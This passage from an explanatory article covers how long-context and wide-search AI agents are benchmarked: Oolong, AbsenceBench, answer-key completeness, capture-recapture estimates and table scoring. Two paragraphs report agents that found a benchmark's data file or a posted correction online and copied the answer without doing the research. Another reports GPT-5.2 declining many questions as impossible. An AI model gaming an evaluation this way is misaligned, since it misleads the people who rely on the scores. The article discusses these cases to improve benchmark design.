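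Models were better at finding a maximum or minimum than at combining many values, and input length affected maximum and minimum questions less. To find the largest classroom, a model only needs to keep track of the largest one so far, whereas an average depends on the size of every classroom.

### How Oolong works

Bertsch and colleagues built the synthetic half of Oolong from ten existing sets of labeled short texts, eight of which they use for testing. The sets include text messages to sort into spam and legitimate messages, news stories to sort by topic, and pairs of sentences that may contradict each other. To keep classification easy, the team removed texts that two modest models both got wrong, which made up at most 0.64% of any set.

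Each text in an input has a date and a user ID but no label. The prompt describes the possible labels and gives the number of texts. Input lengths range from 1,000 to 4 million tokens, each double the previous one, with 400 test questions at each length.

The following made-up input has the same form, with six text messages.

| Date | User | Message |
|---|---|---|
| January 4 | 112 | You have won a £900 prize! Call now |
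| January 9 | 305 | Home soon, don't wait up |
| February 2 | 112 | Update to a new camera phone for free |
| February 17 | 478 | Are you still coming on Sunday? |
| March 3 | 305 | Six chances to win cash, text to enter |
| March 20 | 112 | Running late for lunch, sorry |

A counting question could be how many messages are spam (three), or whether spam is more common than legitimate messages (the numbers are equal). A user question could be who sent the most spam (user 112, with two messages). A timeline question could be whether spam was more common before or after February 10 (before, with two messages against one).

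If a model mistakes the phone offer for a message from a friend, that one mistake affects all four answers. The model counts two spam messages and concludes that spam is less common than legitimate messages, that users 112 and 305 are tied, and that spam is equally common before and after February 10.

The messages in the real spam set average 57 tokens, so an input of 128,000 tokens has room for over 2,000. If a model misclassified 1% of them at random, it would make about 21 mistakes. Some would cancel out, but with equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages, its count of spam would be exactly right only about 9% of the time. A count that is close earns partial credit. The mistakes matter less for a question about which label is more common, because 21 of them would change the answer only if the two counts were close.

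Misclassification is a small part of the difficulty, since supplying every label raised scores by at most 11 points. Timeline questions were the hardest type, probably because the model has to work out which dates come before or after another date instead of just matching a user ID.

The other half of Oolong uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which voice actors play Dungeons & Dragons. An episode usually lasts four or five hours, and its transcript averages 55,000 tokens. Each input contains one to 24 episodes and can be up to 1.3 million tokens long. Fans had recorded every dice roll and spell by hand, and their statistics serve as the answer key. The questions ask, for example, how many rolls there were, how many came up 20, or which spell each character cast first.

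The players don't announce their rolls in a standard form. In one scene, everyone rolls to decide who acts first. The players call out many numbers, correct themselves and joke about their luck, but the scene contains only seven rolls. In another, a player rolls for an attack, learns that a rule reduces its effect, takes the move back and rolls again, and the two rolls count as one.

Memorized statistics are unlikely to help much. When Bertsch and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the episode numbers without the transcripts, it answered an average of 3.3 of 100 questions correctly, and which ones it got right varied between runs.

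### Scores by length

The team revised the paper in October 2026 and added newer models. The table gives percentage scores for seven of the 20 models.

| Model | Synthetic, 8K | Synthetic, 32K | Synthetic, 128K | One episode (55K) | Three episodes (175K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
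| o3 | 86.8 | 63.2 | 37.5 | 50.6 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 | 60.0 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 11.9 | 47.9 | 20.8 |

Of the fifteen models with a score at 128,000 tokens, only Gemini 3 Pro is above 50%. Most of the models in the table can do the task well at 8,000 tokens. Rankings on short inputs are also a poor guide to rankings on long ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro is second at 8,000 tokens but 23 points below Claude Sonnet 4 at 128,000.

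Sandlund calculated that guessing among the plausible answers would score between 16% and 23% on the synthetic questions, depending on length, so DeepSeek-R1 did worse than chance.

Almost every line of Oolong's synthetic inputs matters, while much of its *Critical Role* transcripts is irrelevant chatter. Yet many models score about the same on both at similar lengths. Bertsch and colleagues infer that handling long inputs better in general might raise scores on tasks like these. HoloBench's results suggest otherwise, since the amount of relevant information mattered more there than length. HoloBench is the cleaner comparison because it varies one factor while keeping the questions the same. In Oolong, a dice roll mentioned in conversation is also harder to identify than a spam message, which could offset any advantage of the transcripts' lower density of relevant information.

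These scores don't cover the current best models. The newest OpenAI model in the revised table is GPT-5.2, and the newest Anthropic model is Claude Sonnet 4. Sandlund's 55.6% for GPT-5.4 at 160,000 tokens is higher than GPT-5's 46.4% at 128,000, but the small sample makes the size of the improvement uncertain. *TrajLong* (2026) reports 78.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over three attempts. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only 55.3% in Oolong's own table, so the two sets of scores probably come from different input lengths or settings.

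### Running out of room and declining to answer

A wrong total is only one way to fail. Many of the lowest scores come from models that gave no answer.

Models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out their reasoning before they answer, and the developer limits how many tokens they can produce. In one Oolong run, DeepSeek-R1 had to compare the number of contradictions with the number of entailments among 21 pairs of sentences. It wrote a few sentences about each pair and ran out of tokens on the last few pairs. Discussing 2,000 text messages this way, at 50 tokens each, would take 100,000 tokens before any counting.

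Bertsch and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to classify 2,400 of DeepSeek-R1's responses. It found that 56.3% contained no answer, 75.7% ended mid-sentence, and 26.6% discussed whether the task was possible. On the transcripts, DeepSeek-R1 usually didn't try to label everything, and it outscored GPT-5-nano and o4-mini.

The Gemini models had the same problem on long inputs. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro left 64% of the synthetic questions unanswered, and Gemini 3 Pro left 45% unanswered, even though the input filled only a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's context window. Gemini 3 Pro therefore could not have scored above 55% at that length. At 512,000 tokens, the share that hit the limit dropped to 11.8%, and the team could not explain the drop.

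Letting models reason longer doesn't reliably help. GPT-5-nano did better with a high reasoning setting than a low one on short inputs, but beyond 64,000 tokens the two settings performed about the same. Among Gemini 3 Pro's answers to inputs of the same length, those with longer reasoning were correct less often. Harder questions probably lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, so this doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors.

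OpenAI's models more often declined to answer, describing the task as impossible or impractical. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the synthetic questions and got 44.5% of those right, while GPT-5.2 attempted 32% and got 52.8% of those right. GPT-5 therefore answered about 37% of all the questions correctly, and GPT-5.2 about 17%.

GPT-5.2 had done very well on MRCR, OpenAI's needle test, so its retrieval score did not predict this result. Bertsch and colleagues think it would have scored higher, perhaps much higher, if it had attempted more questions. But it may have chosen the easier ones, in which case its accuracy on the rest would have been below 52.8%. Oolong gives refusals and wrong numbers the same score of zero (apart from partial credit for near misses), though a user might prefer a refusal. A low score can therefore mean that a model counts badly or that it is cautious.

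### Searching the transcripts instead of reading them

Much of a transcript is irrelevant, so an agent could in principle search for the rolls and spells and read only those passages. Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a keyword search tool that returned individual lines of dialogue, and let it run code and take up to five steps. This agent scored 16.2 points lower than GPT-5 reading the full text when the input was one episode, and 17.7 points lower when it was two.

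Keyword search works poorly for this task. When asked for a roll, a player may reply with just a number, and a search for "roll" will miss that line. It will also return lines where people talk about rolling but don't roll. The right interpretation often depends on what the group said several turns earlier, as with the attack the player took back.

Five steps is very few for current agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls. The result shows that a simple search agent cannot replace reading the input, but one allowed more steps might do much better. An agent can also avoid search by splitting the input into small parts and using code to combine the results, as in *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026).

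### Noticing what is missing

To check whether a list is complete, a model has to detect what is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests this in its simplest form. Models receive a document and a copy with about 10% of the lines removed, and must list the missing lines. The documents are poems, sequences of numbers, and proposed changes to software on GitHub. The original and the copy together average only 5,000 tokens.

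A model could reach 100% recall by repeating the whole original, so the team scored answers by F1. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average, 71.2%, with 87.3% on poems, 95.4% on numbers and 30.9% on software changes. A short program that compares the two versions line by line would make no mistakes.

The same models were better at finding added lines than removed ones. When the team inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into the software changes instead of removing lines, the three models they tested had an F1 of at least 86.2%, compared with 29.0% to 35.7% on removed lines. Part of that difference may be because prose from a novel stands out in computer code.

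Fu and colleagues suggest that models detect removed lines less well than inserted ones because a removed line leaves nothing for the model to attend to. As evidence, they report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average F1 rose from 66.9% to 83.3% when they put the words "missing line" wherever they had removed text. But the marker also shows the model how many lines are missing and where, so we would expect the improvement under other explanations too.

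The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better. But an agent reviewing its own list of concerts has a harder task than the one in AbsenceBench, because it has no complete original to compare the list with. Model judges may have a similar weakness. In an example from *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a judge that assessed clinical notes as a whole passed all three versions of a note. Checking each fact separately showed that one was missing, and a physician agreed.

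### Comparing documents with one another

Oolong's questions require a lot of work, but the work grows only in proportion to the input. Twice as many messages need twice as many classifications. Other tasks grow much faster. To find every pair of documents that contradict each other, a model may have to compare each document with all the others, which for $N$ documents makes

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

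comparisons. Three documents need three comparisons, 100 need 4,950, and 1,000 need 499,500.

Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026), in *No More Free Lunch*, examined 12 established tasks, including Oolong and several kinds of retrieval, and found that the work in all of them grows in proportion to the input. They assembled ten tasks in which the work grows faster than the input. One asks for all contradictory claims in a set drawn from medical abstracts. Another mixes questions and documents and asks which documents answer which questions. A third asks for the passages on the rarest topic, and the number of topics increases with the number of passages.

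The team trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, for each of the 22 tasks, so that unfamiliarity with a task would not explain a low score. On the 12 established tasks, the average score fell from 0.910 at 2,000 tokens to 0.788 at 32,000. On the other ten, it fell from 0.851 to 0.511. A test at 2,000 tokens alone would have missed most of the gap between the two groups.

The gap widened on inputs longer than those in training. On a subset of ten tasks, the models' scores at 128,000 tokens were 28% to 100% of their scores at 32,000 tokens when the work grew in proportion to the input, and 4% to 14% when it grew faster.

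A developer who tested only retrieval and simple aggregation would conclude that some designs that use less computation are just as good as a standard model. In a standard model, every token can attend to all the earlier ones, which takes much more computation as inputs grow. One alternative processes each document separately and lets only the question and answer draw on all of them. Singhal and colleagues found that this barely lowered scores on retrieval and simple aggregation tasks. On the tasks with faster growth, it lowered scores by an average of 26.9% at 2,000 tokens and 65.9% at 32,000.

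The experiment used small models and fairly short inputs, so the numbers don't apply to frontier models. A task can still be hard when its work grows slowly with input length. GPT-5's score on Oolong, for example, fell 39 points between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. The number of comparisons is a worst case, because an agent can often rule out most pairs with little work, for instance by comparing only claims about the same drug.

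The contradiction task in *MExAS* only requires the agent to check each statement against its own passage. This is easier than finding contradictions between any two of the 290,956 documents, which would take up to 42 billion comparisons.

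## Building an answer key that is itself complete

Suppose that 100 items meet a task's condition but the answer key has only 90 of them. An agent that finds all 100 has a precision of 90% and fails the task, because ten of its correct items count as wrong. Its F1 score is 94.7%, while an agent that finds only the 90 items in the key gets 100%. A complete key would reverse the two scores. In the classification that Gupta and colleagues use for DeepSearchQA, the thorough agent's response would be "correct with extraneous answers", the class meant for agents that pad their lists with guesses.

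Gaps in an answer key distort scores more as agents improve, because better agents are more likely to find the items that the key lacks. If one key in ten has a gap, a perfect agent can get credit for at most 90% of the tasks.

### Defining the set

Some gaps in an answer key come from the wording of the question. *CMASS* (2026), which documents faulty questions in several search benchmarks, gives an example from DeepSearchQA. The question asks for players drafted by NBA teams from 2015 to 2024 who were born in the first week of August and scored more than 15 points per game "in a season". Sasha Vezenkov did so in the EuroLeague, a European competition, but the key omits him. If the writer meant NBA seasons, more searching would not have revealed the problem. Adding "NBA" before "season" would have fixed it.

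Numerical limits can be vague too. In one DeepSearchQA prompt, displayed on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face, the task is to find urban areas of at least 15,000 people within 400 km by road of Nelson, New Zealand. The answer key lists Richmond, Blenheim and Rangiora. A place near the distance limit could qualify or not depending on the route and the starting point, and the prompt doesn't specify a mapping service.

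Jeong and the DeepSearchQA team fix a date or a source for facts that change. For WideSearch, Wong and colleagues instead chose questions whose answers should not change over time or depend on the reader's location, culture or politics.

Once the boundary is clear, the safest starting point is an official or authoritative list. Another DeepSearchQA question is which restaurants in Germany or a neighboring country were on the World's 50 Best Restaurants lists in both 2022 and 2023, including places 51 to 100. The key writer can check every entry on both lists, and the answer is 11 restaurants. Such a list helps the key writer avoid missing obscure items, but the list or the later checks, such as which countries border Germany, may still contain errors.

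The preference for such lists also affects what benchmarks test. Jeong requires every Ko-WideSearch table to cover a closed set with an authoritative complete list, and explains that sports seasons dominate the hard tier because their two-part tables are the most reliable to build. Nobody has compiled such a list of early-stage drugs, so a benchmark that required one would exclude the investors' searches that Vinogradov and colleagues study. High scores on already enumerated sets may not carry over to those searches.

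### Searching by hand

WideSearch shows how a team can build large tables by hand. Wong and colleagues describe five stages:

1. Annotators select questions from real users and rewrite them until they are clear.
2. An annotator searches the web exhaustively and compiles the table, recording the time taken, the search queries and the number of pages consulted.
3. The team discards questions that a model can answer completely from memory.
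4. The team discards questions that took the annotator too little time or too few pages.
5. A commercial agent attempts the task. The scoring program and human experts both grade its response, and if the similarity between their scores is below 95%, the team revises the question and the key. The team repeats this until the scores agree.

The third and fourth stages make the benchmark harder but do not make the keys more complete. The fifth mainly tests the scoring program. If the annotator and the agent both missed a concert, the program and the experts could agree perfectly while the concert was still missing from the key. This stage can reveal a missing item only if the agent returns it and an expert notices that it is valid.

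The five stages do not include a second, independent enumeration. This is a weakness, because people working alone on WideSearch tasks averaged a cell F1 of only 82.4%. Key builders may have worked more carefully than the people in that test, and Wong and colleagues report that people who check one another's work can reach nearly 100%. But they don't give a measured error rate for the finished keys.

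### Searching again without seeing the first answer

The person who wrote each DeepSearchQA prompt also supplied an answer. Three reviewers then researched the prompt without seeing that answer. When the answers differed, the team decided whether the original answer needed updating, the reviewer was wrong, or the prompt was ambiguous. It removed the ambiguous prompts.

Hiding the first answer matters because a reviewer who starts from a finished list tends to check what is on it rather than look for what is missing. If four people each have an independent 80% chance of finding an item, the chance that all four miss it is 0.16%. But that figure is far too optimistic if they use the same search engine and the only page with the item doesn't appear in its results.

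Independent reviewers can also interpret the question the same way, and the prompt about NBA draftees evidently passed this process. Settling disagreements by majority vote is also risky, since the one reviewer with an extra item may be the only one who found the right page. Gupta and colleagues do not report how often the reviewers disagreed or how many answers changed as a result, so it is hard to tell how many omissions remain.

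### Keys built by agents

Jeong had models do almost all of this work. An agent received a subject, such as an election or a television season, wrote a question and compiled the table from Korean web searches. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-flash built and checked the tables. Each table then had to pass three tests.

| Test | What a model does | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Not memorized | Fills in the table without web access | Reject the table if it gets half the cells or more |
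| Complete set | Lists the members again from the question alone | Reject the table if membership F1 is below 0.7 |
| Confirmed details | Looks up every value again | Drop any column with less than 60% agreement; reject the table if no column is left |

The model that writes the second list is from a different family than the one that built the table, so the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. For sets of 100 or more members, the agent splits the set into ranges, lists each range separately and combines the results. Another model lists the ranges again to catch any that are missing.

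The threshold for completeness is low. Suppose a set has 26 members, the key has 14 of them, and the second agent finds all 26. The F1 between the two lists is $2 \times 14/(14+26) = 0.7$, so the table passes with just over half of its rows. Jeong describes the comparison as a test for accepting tables, not as a way to add the missing members.

Most keys are probably much better than that. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a membership F1 of 94.6%, which would be almost impossible if the keys often lacked many rows. Claude models had no part in building the keys, so the agreement doesn't just come from one model family repeating its own omissions. But the builders and the tested agents both relied on Korean web search, so the agreement could still reflect what the search tool returns.

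Errors in the details are a bigger concern. A column can stay in the table even if two lookups disagree on up to 40% of its values. Suppose each value in the answer key has an independent 95% chance of being right. A table with five columns besides the key columns would then have about 77% of its rows entirely right ($0.95^5$), and an agent with perfect answers would have a row F1 of about 77%. Some of the gap between GPT-5.5's membership F1 of 92.8% and its row F1 of 53.7% may therefore come from errors in the answer keys. Jeong had a native speaker audit a sample of the tables, but did not measure agreement between human annotators.

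Two lookups can also return the same value in different formats. Jeong found that a simple comparison rejected reliable columns because one lookup gave a presidential term as "1948-1960" and the other gave full dates. The final version compares dates at the level of detail they share and ignores units and thousands separators. If a column still fails, the pipeline rewrites the question so that it no longer asks for those values.

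The main advantage of this approach is that Jeong can rerun it when the web changes. With human annotators, each update would cost almost as much as the original search.

### Estimating how many items are still missing

Two independent searches can also show roughly how many items both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

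Suppose one searcher finds 80 valid items and another finds 75, with 60 in common. The second searcher found 60 of the first one's 80 items, or 75%. If that is also the share of the whole set that the second searcher found, then 75 items are 75% of the total:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{80 \times 75}{60} = 100$$

$n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of items each searcher found, and $m$ is the number both found. Together they found $80 + 75 - 60 = 95$ different items, so about five are missing. The estimate has a standard error of about three items even if the assumptions hold, so zero or ten items could easily be missing.

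The calculation assumes that finding an item in one search makes it no more likely to turn up in the other. Web searches break this assumption because famous items are easy for everyone to find. Suppose a set has 60 famous items that both searchers always find and 50 obscure ones that each searcher has an independent 20% chance of finding. On average, each finds 70 items, with 62 in common and 78 different items between them. The formula gives a total of $70 \times 70/62 \approx 79$, which suggests that only one item is missing, but the set has 110 items, so 32 are missing.

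Shared search tools make this worse. If both searchers use an engine that doesn't index a page, neither can find the item on it, and an estimate based on the overlap between their lists won't account for it. Searching in different languages, or with different engines and sources, makes the estimate more trustworthy.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If five of the 60 shared items have different names in the two lists and nobody notices, the overlap falls to 55 and the estimate rises to 109. The estimate will also be much too high if two people deliberately divide the work, because their lists will have little overlap.

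The estimate gives another way to judge Jeong's threshold. If the key and the second list each have 20 valid members and share 14, their F1 is 0.7 and the table passes. The estimated total is $20 \times 20/14$, or about 29, so the key has about 70% of the set. The true share would be lower if both lists favor famous members. Benchmark teams that repeat their searches already have the numbers for this calculation, and publishing them would let readers judge how complete the keys are.

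### Pooling and sampling

Information retrieval researchers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started in 1992, evaluates search systems on collections too large for people to judge in full. Its organizers adopted pooling, a method that Karen Spärck Jones and C. J. van Rijsbergen proposed in 1975. Each system submits a ranked list of documents for a query. The organizers combine the top results, often the first 100 from each system, and people judge the documents in that pool. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant.

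Pooling works well for comparing the systems that contributed to the pool, but it can be unfair to a later system that searches differently. Suppose the pool came from systems that match keywords, and a new system that matches by meaning returns 20 relevant documents, eight of them outside the pool. Those eight count as errors, so the new system's measured precision is 60% when it should be 100%. The older systems' measured recall is also too high, because the denominator leaves out relevant documents that all of them missed. The extra judging in OBLIQ-Bench found many more qualifying tweets, which shows how large the gap can be.

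*Table-as-Search* (2026) applies a similar method to broad web searches where listing every correct answer was infeasible. The team combined correct results from commercial systems such as Exa and Gemini Deep Research, its own agents and human experts. Experts verified the combined table and kept a list of known wrong answers. When a system finds a new valid item, the team can add it to the key. Until then, a system that was not in the pool gets no credit for new valid items it finds, while most of the correct items found by the team's own agent are in the key from the start.

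In TREC's Total Recall track, which ran in 2015 and 2016, systems tried to find nearly all the relevant documents while requesting as few human judgments as possible. A system sent documents to a server, which immediately returned a label for each one, and the system could use the labels to choose what to send next. The organizers measured how recall rose with the number of documents sent. Systems could also declare when they would have stopped, so the track tested whether they could detect that a search was nearly complete. The labels existed before the test, however, so a relevant document that the labelers had missed still counted against any system that found it.

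In legal discovery, lawyers must hand over the relevant documents from a large collection, and they have no answer key to check the result against. They can instead run an elusion test, in which people read a random sample of the documents the lawyers plan to discard. Suppose a review has found 800 relevant documents and discarded 100,000 others. If a sample of 1,500 discarded documents contains three relevant ones, the discarded pile contains an estimated 200, and recall is about $800/1{,}000 = 80\%$. Recall could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 95%, because the estimate rests on only three documents.

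This method avoids the bias toward famous items because every discarded document has the same chance of being sampled. But it needs a fixed collection. The open web has no fixed set of discarded documents to sample, so web benchmarks have to rely on repeated searches.

Lan and colleagues hope that future benchmarks will not need human-verified tables. A model judge can already measure precision by checking on the web whether the rows an agent returned are correct. Measuring recall would still require a list or an estimate of the full set, to determine what the agent left out.

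### Planting the answers

A researcher who puts the qualifying items into a collection knows where they are. Zhang and colleagues did this in two of the MExAS collections.

The documents in CaseHOLD are passages from court opinions that cite an earlier case. For each passage, the original dataset has five possible summaries of the ruling, one of them correct. Zhang and colleagues put a wrong summary into a random 4% of the passages and the correct one into the rest. The wrong summaries were correct summaries from other passages, so an agent could have found suspicious passages by looking for duplicates. The researchers prevented this by removing the 1,981 passages where one of these summaries would have appeared as the correct one.

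For MedQA+, a program turned medical exam questions into clinical notes, inserting a wrong answer in 4% of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then checked the 7,876 notes, rewrote 495 and removed 545 that still could not be answered, for instance because they depended on an X-ray. The team also removed all notes about treatment, drugs and patient management, because those questions are more open-ended. An exam may mark as wrong a treatment that a doctor could reasonably choose, so an agent could disagree with the key without making a medical mistake.

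CLERC builds its answer key from existing information instead of planted errors. Zhang and colleagues searched 1.84 million court decisions for citations of 77 cases, such as "392 U.S. 1" for *Terry v. Ohio*, and then hid the citations. They removed 806 passages in which they could not hide every reference to the cited case. The key records which case the court cited, so it does not depend on anyone's judgment.

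### When a few wrong labels become a large gap

The other MExAS collections rely on labels from people, online programming judges or safety reports. When few documents qualify, even a low error rate in those labels can leave a large share of the correct documents out of the answer key.

Missing labels distort precision more when qualifying documents are rare. If 5,000 of 10,000 documents are labeled "qualifies" and 2% of the other 5,000 also qualify, the key lacks 100 items, and an agent that returns all the qualifying documents and no others has a measured precision of 98%. If only 400 are labeled and 2% of the other 9,600 also qualify, the key lacks 192 items, and the same agent's measured precision falls to 68%. Zhang and colleagues kept qualifying documents to around 5% of each collection to make the search realistic, which also made their keys more sensitive to errors in the original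 labels.

Their audit of false positives gives an idea of the effect. For each collection, they report the average share of documents that agents returned but the key counts as wrong, and the share of a sample of these that GPT-6.2-Sol judged valid. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of how many valid documents the key is missing.

| Collection | In the key (% of documents) | False positives (% of documents) | Judged valid (% of false positives) | Implied completeness of the key |
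|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer | 4.0 | 12.0 | 95 | 26% |
| FEVEROUS | 4.0 | 4.0 | 67 | 60% |
| MedQA+ | 4.0 | 3.6 | 48 | 70% |
| NLI | 4.0 | 1.0 | 61 | 87% |
| CaseHOLD | 4.2 | 0.1 | 63 | 99% |

If GPT-6.2-Sol's judgments are right, the HoVer key has only about a quarter of the unsupported claims in the collection. This would explain why all three agents had a precision of about 20% on HoVer. The figures in the last column could be too high, because they count only the valid documents that an average agent returned. An elusion test, in which human experts read a random sample of the documents that no agent returned, would give an estimate of how many more valid documents there are.

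GPT-6.2-Sol's judgments also need checking. It attributed 80% of the false positives in the programming collection to bad labels, which is doubtful. The question asked which programs the online judge had rejected, and the labels record that. A program that has a real bug but passed the judge's tests is therefore not a correct answer.

Zhang and colleagues screened the labels before using them. For the medical trials, they removed 21 comparisons on which doctors disagreed, 87 that the original dataset's creators had flagged as faulty, and 1,640 that only one doctor had labeled. For the programming tasks, they excluded programs that exceeded the time or memory limit, since those verdicts can depend on the hardware. They also dropped 2,336 problems from one source because its judge was sometimes inconsistent with the problem statement.

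Aggregation tasks are even more sensitive, since one wrong label can change the answer to many questions. Bertsch and colleagues therefore removed the texts from Oolong that both GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 4 Maverick misclassified. One was a story about the soccer player Wayne Rooney with the label "World" instead of "Sports". They removed the largest share, 0.635%, from the text-message set. At that rate, an input of 2,000 messages would have contained about 13 of the removed messages.

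The filter keeps a wrong label if even one of the two models makes the same mistake. It also removes some correctly labeled texts that are hard to classify, which suits Oolong because the benchmark is meant to test counting.

### Changed pages and leaked answers

A key that was complete at release can become wrong later. Gupta and colleagues warn that websites may disappear or change, even when a question refers to a fixed date, and that their benchmark will need periodic manual reviews. If an agency revises its figures for 2023, a country near a threshold may enter or leave the correct set. Closed collections like those in MExAS do not have this problem, because the documents stay fixed along with the key.

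Agents can also find the answer key. *Glasseek* (2026), which covers training and evaluating search agents, describes an agent that guessed its question came from a benchmark called DeepHalluBench. The agent looked for the benchmark's data file online, opened it and found the question next to the answer, "Three Months". The answer was correct, but the agent had done none of the research the question was supposed to test.

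Benchmark teams limit this risk in different ways. Zhang and colleagues blocked internet access and hid other files on the computer. Jeong published the software but provides the questions and answers only on request. For the *Critical Role* half of Oolong, Bertsch and colleagues left the episode numbers out of the prompts. The fans' statistics are public, but the spreadsheets are organized by episode number and contain no transcript text, so a model would first have to work out which episode it was reading. DeepSearchQA offers less protection, since anyone can read its questions and answers together on Hugging Face.

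Keeping an answer key private prevents outsiders from checking it for mistakes. Known errors in a public key can help detect whether an agent has seen it, because an agent that repeatedly reproduces the key's odd omissions probably has.

### Correcting a key after release

Agents can now help find gaps in answer keys. If several of them return the same "wrong" item, a person should check whether it belongs in the set. Zhang and colleagues' audit of false positives shows how many candidates this can produce, although their published scores still use the original labels.

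*CMASS* identifies flaws in benchmark questions and includes some repairs. One question from another benchmark, Total Recall QA, asked for the earliest publication year of animated short films from a group called "1958 comedy films". The answer, 1958, was in the group's name, so an agent could answer without searching. The revised question asks when the films' cartoon series released their first shorts, and the answer is 1930.

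DeepSearchQA's answer key seems to have changed little in public. As of July 2026, Gupta and colleagues' Hugging Face repository showed only four changes, the latest an edit to the description file seven months earlier. The team may have corrected the copy on Kaggle, which runs the leaderboard.

Publishing a correction can leak an answer. In another case in *Glasseek*, an agent found a GitHub discussion where someone had posted a correction to a BrowseComp answer, then repeated the corrected answer in its reasoning.

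Correcting a key also changes old scores. If a team adds Vezenkov to the list of draftees, every response that matched the old key exactly becomes incomplete, and some responses that had failed become correct. Earlier results remain comparable only if the team numbers each version of the key and rescores the saved responses.

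## Scoring: whole-task success against item-level recall

Even with a complete answer key, the evaluator has to match the agent's output to the key and decide how much credit to give an incomplete answer.

### Matching a table to the key

One WideSearch task is to find the top five universities in each of five broad subject areas in the 2025 QS rankings. For each university, the agent has to give the subject ranking, the overall rankings from QS and *Times Higher Education*, the home page, the application deadline and the application fee. EvalScope, a software package that reproduces Wong and colleagues' scoring method, lists the rules for this task, which cover eight columns and 25 rows, or 200 cells. Subject and university together identify a row, because the same university can be in the top five for several subjects.

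The scoring has four steps:

1. A program looks for a Markdown table, a plain-text format that separates columns with vertical bars. If it cannot read the table, the response scores zero.
2. A model judge pairs the column names with those in the answer key, so that "Fee" can match "Application Fee". If the columns still differ in number or meaning, the response scores zero.
3. The judge pairs the subjects and universities in the same way, and the program lines up the rows that share both. A row without a partner counts as extra if it is in the output and as missing if it is in the key.
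4. The program compares the other cells in each pair of rows, using the rule for that column.

The three rankings must match exactly. The home page must be the same web address, though it may be written differently. The judge checks deadlines and fees against written criteria. The month and day must be correct, and the answer must include every fee in the key. Other tasks allow a small difference in a number or a different date format. The judge scores each cell 1 or 0. In an example from Wong and colleagues, the judge accepts "1mtokens" for "1m" but rejects "128ktokens" for "200k".

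Suppose an output for the university task is perfect except for one wrong fee. Its cell F1 is 99.5% and its row F1 is 96%. If the judge instead fails to recognize the name of one university, the program counts that row as both extra and missing, so the output loses credit for all eight of its cells and cell F1 falls to 96%. If the judge recognizes none of the names, the score is zero even though all the information is right.

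A judge could also pair names that refer to different things. Another example has separate rows for "gemini-2.5-flash (thinking)" and "gemini-2.5-flash (non-thinking)". If a judge treated these as the same model, the program could check one model's values against the other's.

An unreadable table loses the most points. Jeong accepts Markdown, JSON and CSV, but Solar-Open-2-preview, a model from Jeong's own company, Upstage, returned a readable table only 62.7% of the time. It often searched extensively and then wrote up its findings as prose or a numbered list. DeepSeek-V4-Pro returned a readable table 87.3% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 98.2% of the time. Assuming unreadable outputs score zero, row F1 on readable tables alone was about 51.5% for DeepSeek and 54.7% for GPT-5.5. This narrows the gap between them from almost nine points to about three, although DeepSeek's readable tables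 may have been the easier ones. A numbered list might be good enough for a human reader, but a program that needs a table could not use it.

Oolong's scoring is more lenient. If an answer is not in the required format, Bertsch and colleagues score the last piece of text that looks like the right kind of answer. A model can still get credit if it states a total and then runs out of tokens while double-checking it.

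WideSearch calls the cell score from the four steps "item-level F1". It cannot be compared with Ko-WideSearch's "Item-F1", which is an F1 score for membership. GPT-5.5's 92.8% on Ko-WideSearch and o3's 52.6% on WideSearch therefore don't show which model is better.

### How reliable the matching is

To test the automated scoring, Wong and colleagues had experts mark every cell in a commercial system's responses to the 200 tasks, one response per task. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the scoring matched the experts' marks 98.0% of the time. The rate for three other judges was 97.8% to 98.3%, so the choice among these four should have little effect on average cell scores.

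The agreement partly results from how the team built the benchmark. Before measuring agreement on commercial responses, the team had revised the tasks until the automated and expert scores for a commercial agent's response were similar. Agreement on cells also doesn't guarantee agreement on whole tables. If the scoring wrongly rejected one correct cell in a thousand at random, a perfect table with 939 cells would fail about 61% of the time. The team doesn't report how often the experts and the program agreed that a whole table was right.

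EvalScope lets each user choose the judge, but according to its documentation, Wong and colleagues recommend a particular version of GPT-4.1 for comparable results. The judge also pairs the columns and rows, so a poor judge can affect every cell in a table, including those that require an exact match.

Jeong avoids this problem by using fixed rules for the main scores, the same ones that helped check the answer keys. The rules allow for different units, different levels of detail in dates, and small differences in large measurements. They also accept a name or place if one version contains the other or if the two share enough words. Anyone who runs the rules on the same output gets the same score. But the rules may reject a correct description in different words, or give full credit for "1948" when the key has the exact day.

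To find out how much correct work the rules reject, Jeong had GPT-5.4-mini review the cells marked wrong in columns of names, places and free text. It accepted "Gangwon Chuncheon" for "Chuncheon, Korea", for example. Row F1 rose by between 0.8 and 4.9 points for the nine models with published results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained the most, rising from 45.0% to 49.9%, which put it level with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 49.8%.

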